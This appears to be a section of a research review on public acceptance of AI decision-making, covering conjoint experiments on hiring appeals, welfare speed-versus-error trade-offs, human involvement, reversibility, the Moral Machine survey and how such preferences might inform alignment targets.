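*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment with 1,919 American job seekers. Three-quarters said an AI system had evaluated them before. Each respondent saw eight pairs of hiring systems, all of which used AI, and chose the system in each pair that they would prefer to be evaluated by.

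The systems differed in who decided, the share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 per cent), and whether they had an independent audit for bias. They also differed in whether applicants got a meaningful explanation, could opt out by asking for a human evaluation from the start, and could appeal a rejection to a human. The table gives each feature's effect on choices, in percentage points.

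| Feature | Baseline | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI suggests, human decides | AI decides alone | +28.7 |
| AI screens applicants first, human decides among the rest | AI decides alone | +25.7 |
| 10% of qualified applicants wrongly rejected | 30% wrongly rejected | +28.5 |
| Appeal | No appeal | +15.6 |
| Opt-out | No opt-out | +12.9 |
| Explanation | No explanation | +12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | No audit | +6.8 |

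Applicants valued having a human decide about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. If the effects add up, a fully automated system with both an appeal and an opt-out (28.5 points) is about as attractive as a human decision with neither. The bias audit had the smallest effect, perhaps because it protects groups but doesn't help an individual who has been rejected.

None of the features required effort or risk from respondents, whereas a real appeal takes time and may fail. As with other forced choices, the results also don't show whether applicants approve of AI hiring at all. When asked separately whether employers have the right to decide this way, respondents averaged 2.85 on a five-point scale, slightly below the middle. Their average willingness to apply to such employers was somewhat higher (3.24), perhaps because people who need a job may apply anyway.

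### Whether applicants want appeals only to correct mistakes

An applicant may want an appeal because it could overturn a wrong rejection, or because being able to answer back is part of being treated with respect, even if the decision stays the same. If applicants cared only about mistakes, they should value an appeal more in a system that makes more of them.

Suppose an appeal overturns half of all wrongful rejections. If a system wrongly rejects 10 of every 100 qualified applicants, the appeal would reverse 5 of those rejections. If it wrongly rejects 30, the appeal would reverse 15. Each percentage point of error lowered the rate at which respondents chose a system by about 1.4 points (28.5 ÷ 20), so the appeal should raise that rate by about 7 points for the more accurate system and 21 for the less accurate one.

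The appeal added 15.0 points when the error rate was 10 per cent, and almost exactly the same when it was 30 per cent. If each percentage point of error is still worth 1.4 points below the range that the experiment covered, even an appeal that overturned every wrongful rejection should have added only about 14 points in the more accurate system.

A result close to zero can also come from an experiment too small to detect a real difference. Wang and colleagues therefore decided in advance that a change of up to 5 points in either direction would count as negligible, and checked whether the whole 90 per cent confidence interval fell within those limits.

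| Feature | Change in its effect as errors rise from 10% to 30% | 90% confidence interval | Negligible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | +0.1 | −2.0 to +2.2 | Yes |
| Opt-out | +0.5 | −1.6 to +2.6 | Yes |
| Explanation | +1.0 | −1.1 to +3.0 | Yes |
| Bias audit | +1.2 | −0.9 to +3.2 | Yes |
| Human decides | −4.6 | −6.7 to −2.5 | No |

Human involvement was the exception. Its effect was 28.5 points at the lowest error rate, 28.9 at the middle one and 23.9 at the highest, although the fall was not significant under a different statistical model and may not be real. If applicants wanted a human to correct the AI's mistakes, the effect should have grown with the error rate, and nothing suggests that it did.

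The answer to the paper's title question therefore seems to be no, at least in its simplest form. It is less clear that applicants were thinking about respect. They may have expected a company with a bad hiring system to handle appeals badly too, which would cancel out the greater need for appeals.

Respondents may also have weighed the features one by one, as a conjoint's table layout encourages. Two other results suggest this. Respondents valued an opt-out equally whether the AI or a human made the decision, although access to a human should matter less to someone who already has one. They also preferred an AI that makes suggestions over one that screens applicants, and the gap was about 3 points whatever the error rate. It should have widened as the error rate rose, because no human sees the applications a screening AI rejects, and a less accurate AI rejects more good ones.

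Researchers could separate these explanations by telling respondents how often appeals succeed. Respondents who still wanted an appeal that almost never changes the result would have to value it for some other reason.

### Appeals against visa and parking decisions

An earlier British experiment, *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023), also found that appeals matter. In December 2019, the researchers asked 2,143 people to choose between systems for processing work visas and residents' parking permits. Parking permits depended on location in one version, which left officials little discretion, and on need in another, which left them a lot. The effects are again in percentage points.

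| Change | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No appeal instead of an appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Algorithm 99% accurate instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Humans make 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| No information about how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |

For parking permits, losing the right of appeal put people off about as much as raising the fee from £10 to £50. This effect was about the same whatever share of the decision humans made, so respondents did not seem to treat an appeal and an official's involvement as substitutes.

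The small effect of human involvement differs sharply from the hiring result, and the wording probably explains some of the difference. In every version, an administrator "processes the application", even when the algorithm makes 100 per cent of the decision, so no system was without a human. It is also hard to picture an official making 75 per cent of a decision. Wang and colleagues' respondents were told more plainly who decides. They were also imagining their own job applications, while most of the British respondents would never need a British visa.

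### Faster benefits and more wrongful refusals

Governments often justify AI in welfare by its speed. A faster system that wrongly refuses more people helps some claimants and harms others. In *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) measured how the public would weigh speed against wrongful refusals.

The researchers asked 987 Americans whether a public servant or an AI program should handle a benefit application, on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). The sample was representative in age, sex and ethnicity, and about a fifth of respondents claimed benefits. The public servant would take eight weeks. The AI would be one to six weeks faster but make 5 to 30 per cent more wrongful rejections. Each person rated 36 combinations of speed and error.

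Among the 506 people who answered from their own point of view, ratings of the AI stayed the same when a wait one week shorter came with 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections. People could rate two AI programs equally on this basis and still want neither. In a second study, in Britain, an AI that was exactly as fast and accurate as public servants received an average rating of 45.4, which slightly favours the humans.

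The British study had 1,462 participants, about half of them claimants of Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit. They valued a one-week shorter wait as much as 5 points of accuracy, twice as much as participants in the United States did. But the wait for a public servant was four weeks instead of eight, so a week was a quarter of the wait instead of an eighth. Per eighth of the wait, the two rates are almost identical (2.4 and 2.5 points), which suggests that people judged the time saved as a proportion of the total wait.

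The phrase "5% more false rejections" is also ambiguous. If public servants wrongly reject 20 applicants in 100, 5% more could mean 25 or 21. The researchers read it as percentage points, which gives 25, but some respondents may not have.

The published version, *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use* (2025), adds a third study that removes this ambiguity. In it, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. They read that public servants took 40 working days and wrongly rejected 30 per cent of applicants, and that a "10% higher chance" of wrongful rejection meant 33 per cent. On average, participants would accept about 0.2 per cent more wrongful rejections in exchange for a 1 per cent shorter wait.

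Respondents would therefore accept about 2.5 per cent more wrongful rejections to shorten the wait by a working week, an eighth of its length. That number is close to the first study's 2.4, but here it meant an increase from 30 to 30.75 applicants in 100, less than a third of the increase that 2.4 percentage points would mean. The comparison is rough because these respondents chose between AI programs and had no human option, but it is still a good reason not to tell a welfare agency that the public will accept 2.4 more wrongful refusals in every 100 for each week saved.

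### What claimants and other people got wrong about each other

Claimants were less willing than other people to let the AI decide at every combination of speed and accuracy. The gap averaged 5.9 points in the American study and 5.7 in the British one.

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan also asked some people in each group to answer as a member of the other group would. The table shows how far the average guesses were from the other group's real answers.

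| Study | Non-claimants guessing about claimants | Claimants guessing about non-claimants |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 6.4 too high | 4.8 too low |
| United Kingdom | 4.2 too high | 0.9 too low (not significant) |

The American non-claimants' error of 6.4 points is about the size of the real gap, so they were guessing that claimants felt just as they did. This tendency to assume that other people share one's views is the "false consensus" in the first paper's title. American claimants did much the same, placing non-claimants only about a point above themselves. The evidence that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them comes mainly from Britain, where the researchers paid people 3p for each guess within 5 points of the truth. Non-claimants who had claimed other benefits in the past, or who knew a claimant, did not guess noticeably better.

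The gap between the groups probably isn't due to the different wording each group saw. Claimants imagined applying for a benefit themselves, while non-claimants imagined someone else in their city applying, and people may be more relaxed about a machine judging a stranger. But American non-claimants who were asked to imagine being the applicant gave almost the same ratings as those who imagined someone else applying.

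Greater concern about mistakes doesn't seem to be the cause either. Compared with non-claimants in the third study, claimants gave accuracy about 9 per cent less weight and speed about half as much, although they are the ones who have to wait. The researchers suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise. Claimants also underestimated how much accuracy mattered to non-claimants, so their insight looks less impressive in this study.

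### An appeal that changed nothing

In the British welfare study, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan told a random half of the respondents that claimants could appeal to a public servant. These respondents were more likely to believe that an appeal was possible, but they were not significantly more willing to let the AI decide.

This seems to conflict with the hiring and permit experiments. The most likely reason is that each person in the welfare study read about only one arrangement, so nobody compared a system that allowed appeals with one that didn't. An appeal, like an error rate, may be hard to value without a comparison. The question was also different. An appeal can make one AI program more attractive than another without persuading anyone to prefer a program to a public servant, and many people may think they could appeal against the public servant too.

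If so, an agency that has already decided to use AI would please people by adding an appeal process, but it should not expect this to change the minds of those who want a human to decide. That conclusion rests on a single null result and should be tested by showing the same people both arrangements.

### Four degrees of human involvement

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, divided human involvement into four steps. They asked 1,598 Americans about three decisions: where to send police patrols, which pupils to admit to a school, and where to settle refugees. Each person read about only one of these arrangements, applied to all three decisions:

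- **Human only:** an official or a board analyses the case and decides.
- **High involvement:** an algorithm makes an assessment, and the human always makes one too before deciding.
- **Low involvement:** the human usually relies on the algorithm alone and only sometimes analyses the case.
- **Machine only:** the algorithm decides, and no human can override it.

Respondents rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

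| Decision | Human only | High involvement | Low involvement | Machine only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police patrols | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
| School admissions | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 |
| Refugee placement | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 |
| All three | 4.89 | 5.20 | 4.84 | 4.64 |

Every average is above 4, the middle of the scale, and the differences are small. Across all three decisions, people rated low involvement about as fair as a human working alone, which resembles the finding that a judge's brief review is enough in court. But they rated high involvement 0.36 points above low, so they did notice how much work the human did. High involvement saves no labour, because the human still analyses every case.

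In the school admissions scenario, people rated low human involvement significantly below human judgement, which is a reason not to rely on occasional checks. The human decider was a board in this scenario and a single official in the other two, so respondents may have felt that more was lost when the board stopped looking at most cases.

How fair a machine seems evidently depends on which human it would replace. For police patrols, people rated the human and the machine almost exactly the same. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that this reflects a loss of trust in the police after events such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020.

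Beliefs about accuracy explain only part of the fairness ratings. People expected high human involvement to give the most accurate results, which accounts for much of its lead over a human alone. But they rated the machine less fair than the human even though they expected the two to be about equally accurate (4.83 and 4.90 out of 7). This result, from the patrol, school and refugee decisions, fits better with the hiring experiment, where wanting a human also had little to do with the number of mistakes, than with the American bail experiment, where doubts about accuracy explained part of the gap.

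In the low-involvement version, the human could reverse any decision. The 0.20-point difference between low involvement and the machine alone therefore combines the effects of that power and of the occasional checks. No version described an official who checked some cases but could not change the result, or one who could change results but never did.

### Whether a mistake can be undone

Whether a wrong decision can be undone may explain why people accept machines in some roles and not others, but no published experiment seems to have varied this at random while keeping everything else the same.

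The nearest attempt is by Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*. They gave 1,201 people in Britain descriptions of tax administration, welfare and bail, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how far they felt the country was losing control over important decisions. The average was 4.14 when humans did the work and about 4.50 when an AI did it faster and more cheaply. It rose to 5.43 when respondents also read that the state had become so dependent on the AI that it could hardly go back.

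This is weak evidence about reversibility itself. In the tax version, the same paragraph said that the agency had laid off its human auditors, that the AI had made systematic errors, and that nobody left had the expertise to find the cause, any of which could worry a reader. Respondents who instead read that AI decisions were hard to challenge, or that nobody knew how the AI reached them, had nearly the same averages (5.36 and 5.43), so people may have been reacting to bad news in general. Also, the irreversible step was the government's choice to rely on AI, and a taxpayer could still have got a wrong bill corrected.

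*Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an AI agent, includes actions that differ in reversibility. The agent sends an email to a professor, which can't be undone, and searches a folder for a payment deadline, which does no lasting harm. But the tasks also differ in privacy and in how serious a mistake would be, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reversibility. The story about Andy's life support has a similar problem, since keeping him alive is both the reversible choice and the one that doesn't kill him.

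The experiments on appeals are therefore the best substitute, though an imperfect one. An applicant can win an appeal after the job has gone to somebody else, and an agency can discover its own mistake and repay a claimant who never complained. An appeal also offers things besides correction, such as a hearing and contact with a human. If the value applicants place on appeals doesn't depend on how many mistakes there are to correct, as the hiring experiment suggests, that value is a poor measure of how much they care about undoing mistakes.

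The appeal experiments also cover only decisions that someone could reconsider, at least in principle, such as those on job applications, visas and benefit claims. They show that people like to have a way to correct such decisions, but they can't show how much more reluctant people are to use a machine when no correction is possible, as with a missile strike.

An experiment could directly test whether the gap in public acceptance between an official and an AI widens when mistakes are permanent. It could describe an agency that wrongly stops a tenant's housing benefit, causing the tenant to lose the flat. In one version, the tenant gets the flat back when the agency admits its mistake, and in the other the loss is permanent. The error rate and the right of appeal would be the same in both. Researchers would need to test each version with an official and with an AI, because people probably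 want more caution from any decision-maker whose mistakes are permanent.

Even this test would not separate permanence from severity, because losing a home for good is also worse than losing it for a month. The researchers would need a third version with a temporary loss that respondents consider as bad as the permanent one, such as a year in a hostel before the tenant gets the flat back.

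## What the cases share and where they differ

Drones, clinics, courts, cars and benefit offices differ in how often the decision-maker errs, whether anyone can undo a mistake, how much power a human keeps and what is at stake. The table sets out the evidence on these four features in each domain. Researchers used different scales, so the size of an effect can be judged only within its own domain. Effects in points are changes in the percentage of people choosing an option, unless the row refers to a rating or a scale.

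| Feature | Domain | Randomised? | Effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Lethal force | Yes | 14% choose the autonomous drone at equal risk, 62% when the piloted one is modestly riskier | Firm |
| Error rate | Medicine | Yes | +13 points for beating a specialist instead of matching a general practitioner | Firm |
| Error rate | Sentencing and bail | No | Doubts about accuracy account for 29% of the fairness gap | Weak |
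| Error rate | Driving | Partly | 37% would use a car as safe as a careful driver, 57% a slightly safer one | Moderate |
| Error rate | Hiring and public services | Yes | +28.5 points when wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | Firm |
| Reversibility | Medicine | Not on its own | Machine rated 0.5 to 0.8 below a human for ending life support, about equal for continuing it | Weak |
| Reversibility | Hiring and public services | Only as a right of appeal | +9 to +16 points between systems, but none when people judge one arrangement | Firm for appeals, weak for reversibility |
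| Reversibility | Lethal force, courts, driving | No | Unknown | None |
| Human control | Lethal force | Yes | Officers' trust 0.09 higher (scale of 0 to 1) for shared control than full autonomy | Moderate, officers only |
| Human control | Medicine | Yes | +18 points for a clinician's presence | Firm |
| Human control | Sentencing and bail | Yes | A judge's final say closes the fairness gap | Firm on average, weaker effect among Black liberals |
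| Human control | Driving | For blame only | Human blamed 3 to 17 points (out of 100) more than the machine when both err | Mixed |
| Human control | Hiring and public services | Yes | +26 to +29 points in hiring, +1 to +4 for visas and permits | Firm direction, uncertain size |
| Stakes | Medicine | Yes | No significant difference between a life-threatening illness and a milder one | One experiment |
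| Stakes | Sentencing and bail | With other differences | Fairness gap of 0.35 for a refund and 0.56 for a prison term, not significantly different | Weak |
| Stakes | Driving | Not on its own | Cars must be about 5 times as safe for deaths, 2.4 to 4 times for injuries | Moderate |
| Stakes | Lethal force, hiring and public services | Not on its own | Unknown | None |

### Accuracy and human control

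People are more willing to accept a machine with a better record, wherever researchers have varied the record. In most domains, they are also more willing when a human has the final say. A good record doesn't seem to replace human control, since job applicants wanted a human to decide at least as much when the hiring system was accurate as when it wasn't.

The court experiments did not vary how often the algorithm was wrong. The closest evidence is a German survey by Rebitschek and co-authors, which Bonnefon and colleagues describe. A representative sample guessed that human experts are wrong 20 to 30 per cent of the time when they predict who will default on a loan or commit another crime. As with cars, people held machines to a higher standard, and wanted them to be wrong less than 10 per cent of the time. Bonnefon and colleagues think the sample probably underestimated how often experts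 are wrong, so an algorithm could be clearly better than the experts it replaces and still make more mistakes than people would accept.

A single error rate also doesn't show who the errors harm. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, an algorithm that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It was wrong about as often for Black defendants as for White ones, but its mistakes more often favoured White defendants. In the research that Bonnefon and colleagues review, people want bail algorithms to have the same false positive rate for every race, so that harmless people are equally likely to be marked as dangerous. For university admissions, they prefer similar admission rates across groups. Most of the experiments in the table gave respondents one overall figure, so their results may not apply to a machine that is accurate on average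 but much worse for some people.

Human control has less consistent effects than accuracy because the human's job differs from case to case. A judge has time to reject a machine's recommendation, but a driver may not. This may be why human control reassures people in court but can leave a driver with the blame after a crash.

The largest gap in the table is the lack of evidence on reversibility. People object more to machines that launch missiles than to machines that process benefit claims, but this is poor evidence that reversibility affects acceptance, because a missile strike is harder to undo, does more harm and requires a different kind of judgement.

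### When people see two options at once

Error rates seem to matter most when people can compare two options, whether or not one of them is a human. In the 2018 surgery experiments, most people chose the computer over a doctor when it had a better success rate, but the better rate had no significant effect when each person judged only one of them. The drone experiment and the conjoints on rashes and hiring also asked people to choose between two options, and in the conjoints both options used AI.

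Some apparent exceptions fit this explanation. German respondents' ratings of hospital AI changed by about 0.7 points when its error rate changed, even though they were not offered a doctor as an alternative. The descriptions said that the AI made fewer or more mistakes than doctors, so respondents still had a comparison. The explanation may also account for why a right of appeal attracted people choosing between systems but not British respondents who read about only one.

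The 2018 result for people who judged a single decider doesn't fit this pattern well. They had also read doctors' average success rate, so they could make a comparison, but a better record still made no significant difference. Being asked whether one decider is entitled to decide, rather than which decider to choose, may have mattered more than having a comparison.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing people both deciders with their success rates and asking how permissible each one is. If the success rate still had no effect, the change of question would explain the 2018 result better than the comparison would.

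The format of the experiments also can't explain why people prefer humans in the first place, because people preferred a doctor to a computer with the same record whether they saw the two together or only one. It can't explain results within a single experiment either, such as the finding that applicants valued an appeal equally at every error rate.

Side-by-side comparison doesn't help machines in general, either. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, the review that MIT Sloan summarised, pooled 442 results from 163 studies. AI did better when different people judged the human and the AI than when the same people judged both. This makes sense if many of the studies gave the human and the AI similar track records or none, because people judging both would then mainly be comparing who decides. Forcing people to choose can exaggerate a preference for the human.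 Some of the studies in which the same people judged both probably showed them one after the other, so the review is only a rough test of side-by-side comparison.

Which format is more realistic depends on whose opinion matters. A hospital buying a diagnostic program can compare the program's record with its doctors', and a government can compare driverless cars with human drivers before it licenses the cars. A patient or defendant usually meets only one decision-maker and learns little about its record. Bracic and colleagues note that clinics rarely tell patients how well an AI performs. A machine's accuracy may therefore persuade the organisation that adopts it without reassuring the people affected by its decisions, unless someone shows them both records.

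### Severe harm and moral judgement

A decision can be "high stakes" because it is severe, meaning that a mistake would do great harm, or because it has moral content, meaning that someone has to weigh values as well as establish facts. Diagnosing leukaemia is severe but mostly factual, while settling a quarrel between neighbours over a fence may involve much moral judgement and little harm. Sentencing a burglar is both severe and moral, so it is a poor case for telling the two apart.

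Nyilasy and colleagues came close to varying moral content alone. They told 302 Americans about a clothing company that wanted to keep forced labour out of its supply chain, although strict standards would reduce its profits. For half, the company had already adopted outside rules and needed someone to enforce them. For the other half, it had no rules yet and needed someone to decide what counted as acceptable treatment of workers. The harm was the same in both versions, but people leaned further towards the human for making rules (34.5 on a scale where 100 meant the AI) than for enforcing them (46.9).

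People's reasons changed with the task. When the job was to enforce rules, 35 per cent mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives, and 33 per cent said that moral decisions need a human. When the job was to make rules, those shares were 18 and 52 per cent.

The difference is modest. A randomly chosen person who had read about enforcement would be more favourable to AI than a randomly chosen person from the other group only about six times in ten. The difference may reflect people's beliefs about AI's ability as well as their moral views, because following a written rule is easier than working out a good one.

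Many people must have answered the enforcement question near one end of the scale or the other, because the standard deviation was 38, and answers spread evenly along the scale would have a standard deviation of about 29. The average of 46.9 therefore does not mean that most people were indifferent.

When Nyilasy and colleagues showed people only one of the two enforcers, people were more willing to buy the product if that enforcer was the AI. On a seven-point scale, willingness to buy a company's athletic shoes averaged 4.88 when an AI checked its factories and 4.53 when an executive did. Among Australian students, the figures were 5.14 and 4.64 for milk, and 4.86 and 4.48 for T-shirts. The AI's lead disappeared when people compared the two directly, a pattern Qin and colleagues found across many studies. However, the question also changed, from whether people would buy the product to which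 enforcer would be more ethical.

These shopping scenarios also gave the human a bonus or other financial reason to ignore bad suppliers. The researchers did this to test whether people trust AI more where self-interest is a danger. People might have trusted an inspector with no stake in the profits as much as the AI.

### One hundred uses of AI

A broader survey, *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), shows how severity and moral content combine across many decisions. It asked 589 Americans to rate 12 uses of AI each, from a set of 100. For each use, they ticked any of five descriptions that applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. They then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7.

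Letting AI decide to launch conventional bombs or missiles averaged 1.34, and letting it set criminal sentences without human review averaged 1.85. Surgery by a robot with no doctor present scored nearly as low, at 1.90, as did passenger planes with no pilot on board, at 1.94. Flying a plane rarely requires a moral judgement, so the prospect of severe harm seems enough to make people refuse. Moral content may matter more when the harm is smaller. An AI judge for small claims scored 2.64, while AI that automatically issued traffic tickets and minor penalties scored 3.70. Issuing tickets is closer to enforcing a rule, but people also considered it less risky.

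Perceived risk cannot explain all the differences. Ninety-four per cent of respondents ticked "risky" for a driverless car with nobody on board, slightly more than for sentencing, but the car scored 3.43.

Eriksson and colleagues used the five qualities to predict how acceptable each use would be. Their model for organisations' uses of AI starts at 5.92 and adds or subtracts an amount for each quality, in proportion to the share of people who ticked it:

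Acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risk + 1.05 × benefit − 2.27 × dishonesty − 2.62 × unnaturalness − 0.99 × reduced accountability

For sentencing, the shares were 0.91, 0.20, 0.39, 0.50 and 0.62, which give a predicted rating of 1.83. The actual rating was 1.85. For managing electricity and water systems, where a failure could also kill people, the shares were 0.81, 0.39, 0.03, 0.29 and 0.49, which give a predicted rating of 3.69. The actual rating was 3.51. Dishonesty accounts for 0.82 of the 1.86-point gap between the two predictions, unnaturalness for 0.55, and risk for only 0.16.

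The comparison is flawed because the sentencing item ruled out human review and the electricity item did not mention it. Controlling air traffic "without human oversight" scored only 2.20, although people considered it hardly riskier than managing electricity and water. People may therefore object to AI sentencing partly because no human is involved.

It is also unclear what the 39 per cent who called AI sentencing dishonest meant. Some may have ticked any negative word for a practice they disliked. If so, answers about the qualities would partly measure acceptability itself, which would help explain why they predict it.

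This matters for the study's main result, that the five qualities predicted 91.4 per cent of the variation in average acceptability. The researchers calculated this by fitting a model to 99 uses, predicting the remaining one, and repeating this for every use. Risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6 per cent. To check whether disapproval was inflating the result, Eriksson and colleagues measured each quality separately among people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, then averaged the two. The qualities still predicted 46.6 per cent of the variation. They clearly carry some information beyond general approval, but 91.4 per cent probably overstates how much.

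The high figure also applies only to averages. Differences between the uses explained 36.7 per cent of the variation in individual ratings. The model is therefore much better at ranking uses of AI by public acceptance than at predicting how a particular person will rate them.

### Hypothetical stories and real behaviour

Most of these respondents risked nothing by their answers, and the two large reviews disagree about how this affects the results. Zehnle and colleagues found less aversion in more realistic studies, which suggests that imaginary scenarios exaggerate people's resistance. Qin and colleagues found that responses to AI were more favourable in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour, which suggests that imaginary scenarios understate it.

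Both could be right, since a study can have a realistic setting and still measure only opinions. The reviews also cover different experiments, and their findings on robots conflict. Robots received the most negative reactions in Zehnle and colleagues' review but did better than disembodied algorithms in Qin and colleagues'. Only 67 of the 440 results that Zehnle and colleagues pooled concerned behaviour, so neither direction is certain.

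Some researchers have begun to use real tasks. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks* (Abel, Dawi and colleagues, 2026), 1,491 American volunteers wrote fundraising messages for a non-profit that tackles food insecurity. The researchers randomly varied whether humans or AI evaluated the messages, which let them study how people act when a machine judges their work. For more serious decisions, the nearest equivalent would be to record whether people choose a human or a machine when a real clinic or small claims court offers both.

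The wording and setting of a question can greatly affect ratings. Americans surveyed by Eriksson and colleagues rated the acceptability of AI deciding to launch conventional weapons at 1.34 out of 7. A few months later, Americans surveyed by Jungherr and colleagues rated the appropriateness of an autonomous defence system at 4.31 out of 7. The second system was defensive, and respondents rated it alongside five other military uses. The first group rated weapons launches among a random selection of organisations' uses of AI, such as paying salaries. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much so quickly, so differences between versions of the same question are much more reliable than any absolute level of support.

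### Samples and countries

Most respondents came from online panels, whose members may be more comfortable with technology than other people. Large effects seem to hold despite this. Bracic and colleagues' results held when they weighted their sample and controlled for respondents' characteristics. Small effects are less reliable. The extra blame on a human who shares control of a car almost disappeared in a more representative sample, and the small rise in support for an autonomous drone at equal risk was no longer statistically significant after weighting.

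Most of the evidence comes from a few countries. The data on weapons cover the most countries, with surveys in nine and an experiment on error rates in four. The court and hiring experiments come mainly from the United States, with a few from Japan and Britain. Qin and colleagues found stronger aversion to AI in countries with high levels of education and internet use, and more appreciation of it where unemployment is low. The most studied countries tend to have educated populations with high internet use, so the experiments may overstate average aversion worldwide. This is a guess, and it may not hold for every country. Before they knew the outcome, Chinese respondents objected to a self-driving system at least as strongly as North Americans had.

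### Whether opinions have changed

Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion has fallen almost to zero in the most recent studies, which seems important because many of the best-known experiments predate current AI systems. Aversion fell most clearly in judgements of performance and competence, which suggests that people now doubt machines' abilities less. Other objections may be fading more slowly.

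An average near zero can combine a preference for AI in some decisions with a preference for humans in others. Qin and colleagues found that people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they saw it as more capable than humans and the decision did not seem to need personal treatment. Otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. If recent studies have included a larger share of decisions of the first kind, the overall average would move towards zero even if nobody had changed their mind.

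None of the main experiments on lethal force, medicine or courts appears to have been repeated recently with the same wording and a comparable sample. The closest thing to a repeated measurement comes from the courts, where Chen and colleagues found that people rated algorithms as less fair than judges in both 2020 and 2021. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues found the gap again in experiments published in July 2026. The gap has evidently not disappeared, but the designs differ too much to show whether it has shrunk.

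Results that depend on respondents' own assumptions about AI will probably become outdated soonest. The 7 per cent who chose an autonomous drone without any information about its accuracy had to guess how good it was, and people might guess differently now. Results should last longer when respondents read a story in which the human and the machine were equally accurate, although people may find equal accuracy easier to believe as they see machines perform well.

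Wider use might also increase acceptance. Eriksson and colleagues found that people who had experienced a particular use of AI rated it as more acceptable, with a typical correlation of 0.34 for personal uses and 0.21 for uses by organisations. People who already approve of a use are more likely to try it, which could explain much of the correlation for personal uses. This is a weaker explanation for uses by organisations, because employees and customers often have no say in them.

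Few people will gain direct experience of the most contested uses. On a scale from 1 to 5, experience averaged 2.31 for AI hiring without human review, 1.27 for AI sentencing, and 1.07 for AI decisions to launch conventional weapons. Opinions about AI sentencing and weapons launches are more likely to depend on news reports and on what people see AI do elsewhere.

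## Should alignment targets follow these intuitions?

Survey experiments can show what people will accept from a machine, but not how much weight a developer should give public opinion when choosing an alignment target. That weight may differ between rules about when a machine should hand a decision back to a person and rules about what it should decide.

### When a machine should hand a decision back

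Developers can learn more from the experiments about handing decisions back to people, because in most domains participants wanted a human to have the final say. A developer who followed this preference would have a hiring program rank the applicants, let a manager choose among them, and send any appeal to a person.

Such rules need exceptions, even by the public's own standards. In the drone experiment, about half the respondents seem to have wanted a human pilot only if the pilot was no more likely than the software to hit civilians. An alignment target that always left the choice to a pilot would go against their wishes and could lead to more deaths. If pilots misidentify 8 targets in 100 and the software misidentifies 4, leaving 100 decisions to pilots leads to 4 more strikes on the wrong people.

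A review by Bonnefon and colleagues describes another argument for letting machines decide. Choosing who lives and who dies distresses the person who has to do it, and others will blame that person whatever the choice, whereas a machine doesn't suffer. But relieving a judge of a painful decision is not obviously good for the defendant, who may want the judge to find it painful. The machine's designers must also set its priorities in advance, so part of the burden moves to them.

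### Whom a driverless car should spare

The largest collection of opinions about what a machine should decide comes from the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions made there by over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

Each visitor saw a driverless car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should spare. One of the 13 dilemmas in a session was completely random. The other 12 contrasted groups by species, number, age, sex, fitness or social status, with two dilemmas for each. The website also varied whether the car had to swerve, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This made it a very large conjoint experiment with nine features.

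The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher for young characters than for old ones, so people spared the young in about three out of four dilemmas between the two. People also favoured women, fit people, people of high status and pedestrians who obeyed the law. They had only slight preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for keeping the car on course.

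These answers partly conflict with the only official guidelines at the time, which a German ethics commission proposed in 2017. The commission put human life above animal life, as the public did, but prohibited any distinction by age. Awad and colleagues don't think governments must defer to the public on this, but they warn of a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children.

Preferences also varied between countries. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters: a Western one with North America and much of Europe, an Eastern one that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and a Southern one with Latin America and places with French influence. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Countries with more economic inequality showed a stronger preference for saving people of high status. A single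 worldwide rule would therefore favour the young more than people in the Eastern cluster want. Separate national rules would avoid that, but they could make cars in more unequal countries give more priority to people of high status.

The visitors were volunteers, many of them young men. The scenarios treated everyone's age and fate as certain, though a car could not determine either with certainty. Visitors who thought a car shouldn't rank people had no way to say so and could only follow a neutral rule, such as always staying on course. The answers show whom people would spare if a car must choose, but not whether they want cars to make that choice.

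### Turning votes into a decision rule

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18 million comparisons by 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors to build a rule that a car could apply in a split second. Their method has four steps:

1. People compare pairs of outcomes, such as killing two adults or one child.
2. A program estimates how much weight each person gives to each of 23 features, such as the number of victims and how many of them are girls, doctors or dogs.
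3. The program averages everyone's weights into a single set.
4. In an emergency, the car uses these weights to score each available outcome and picks the one with the highest score.

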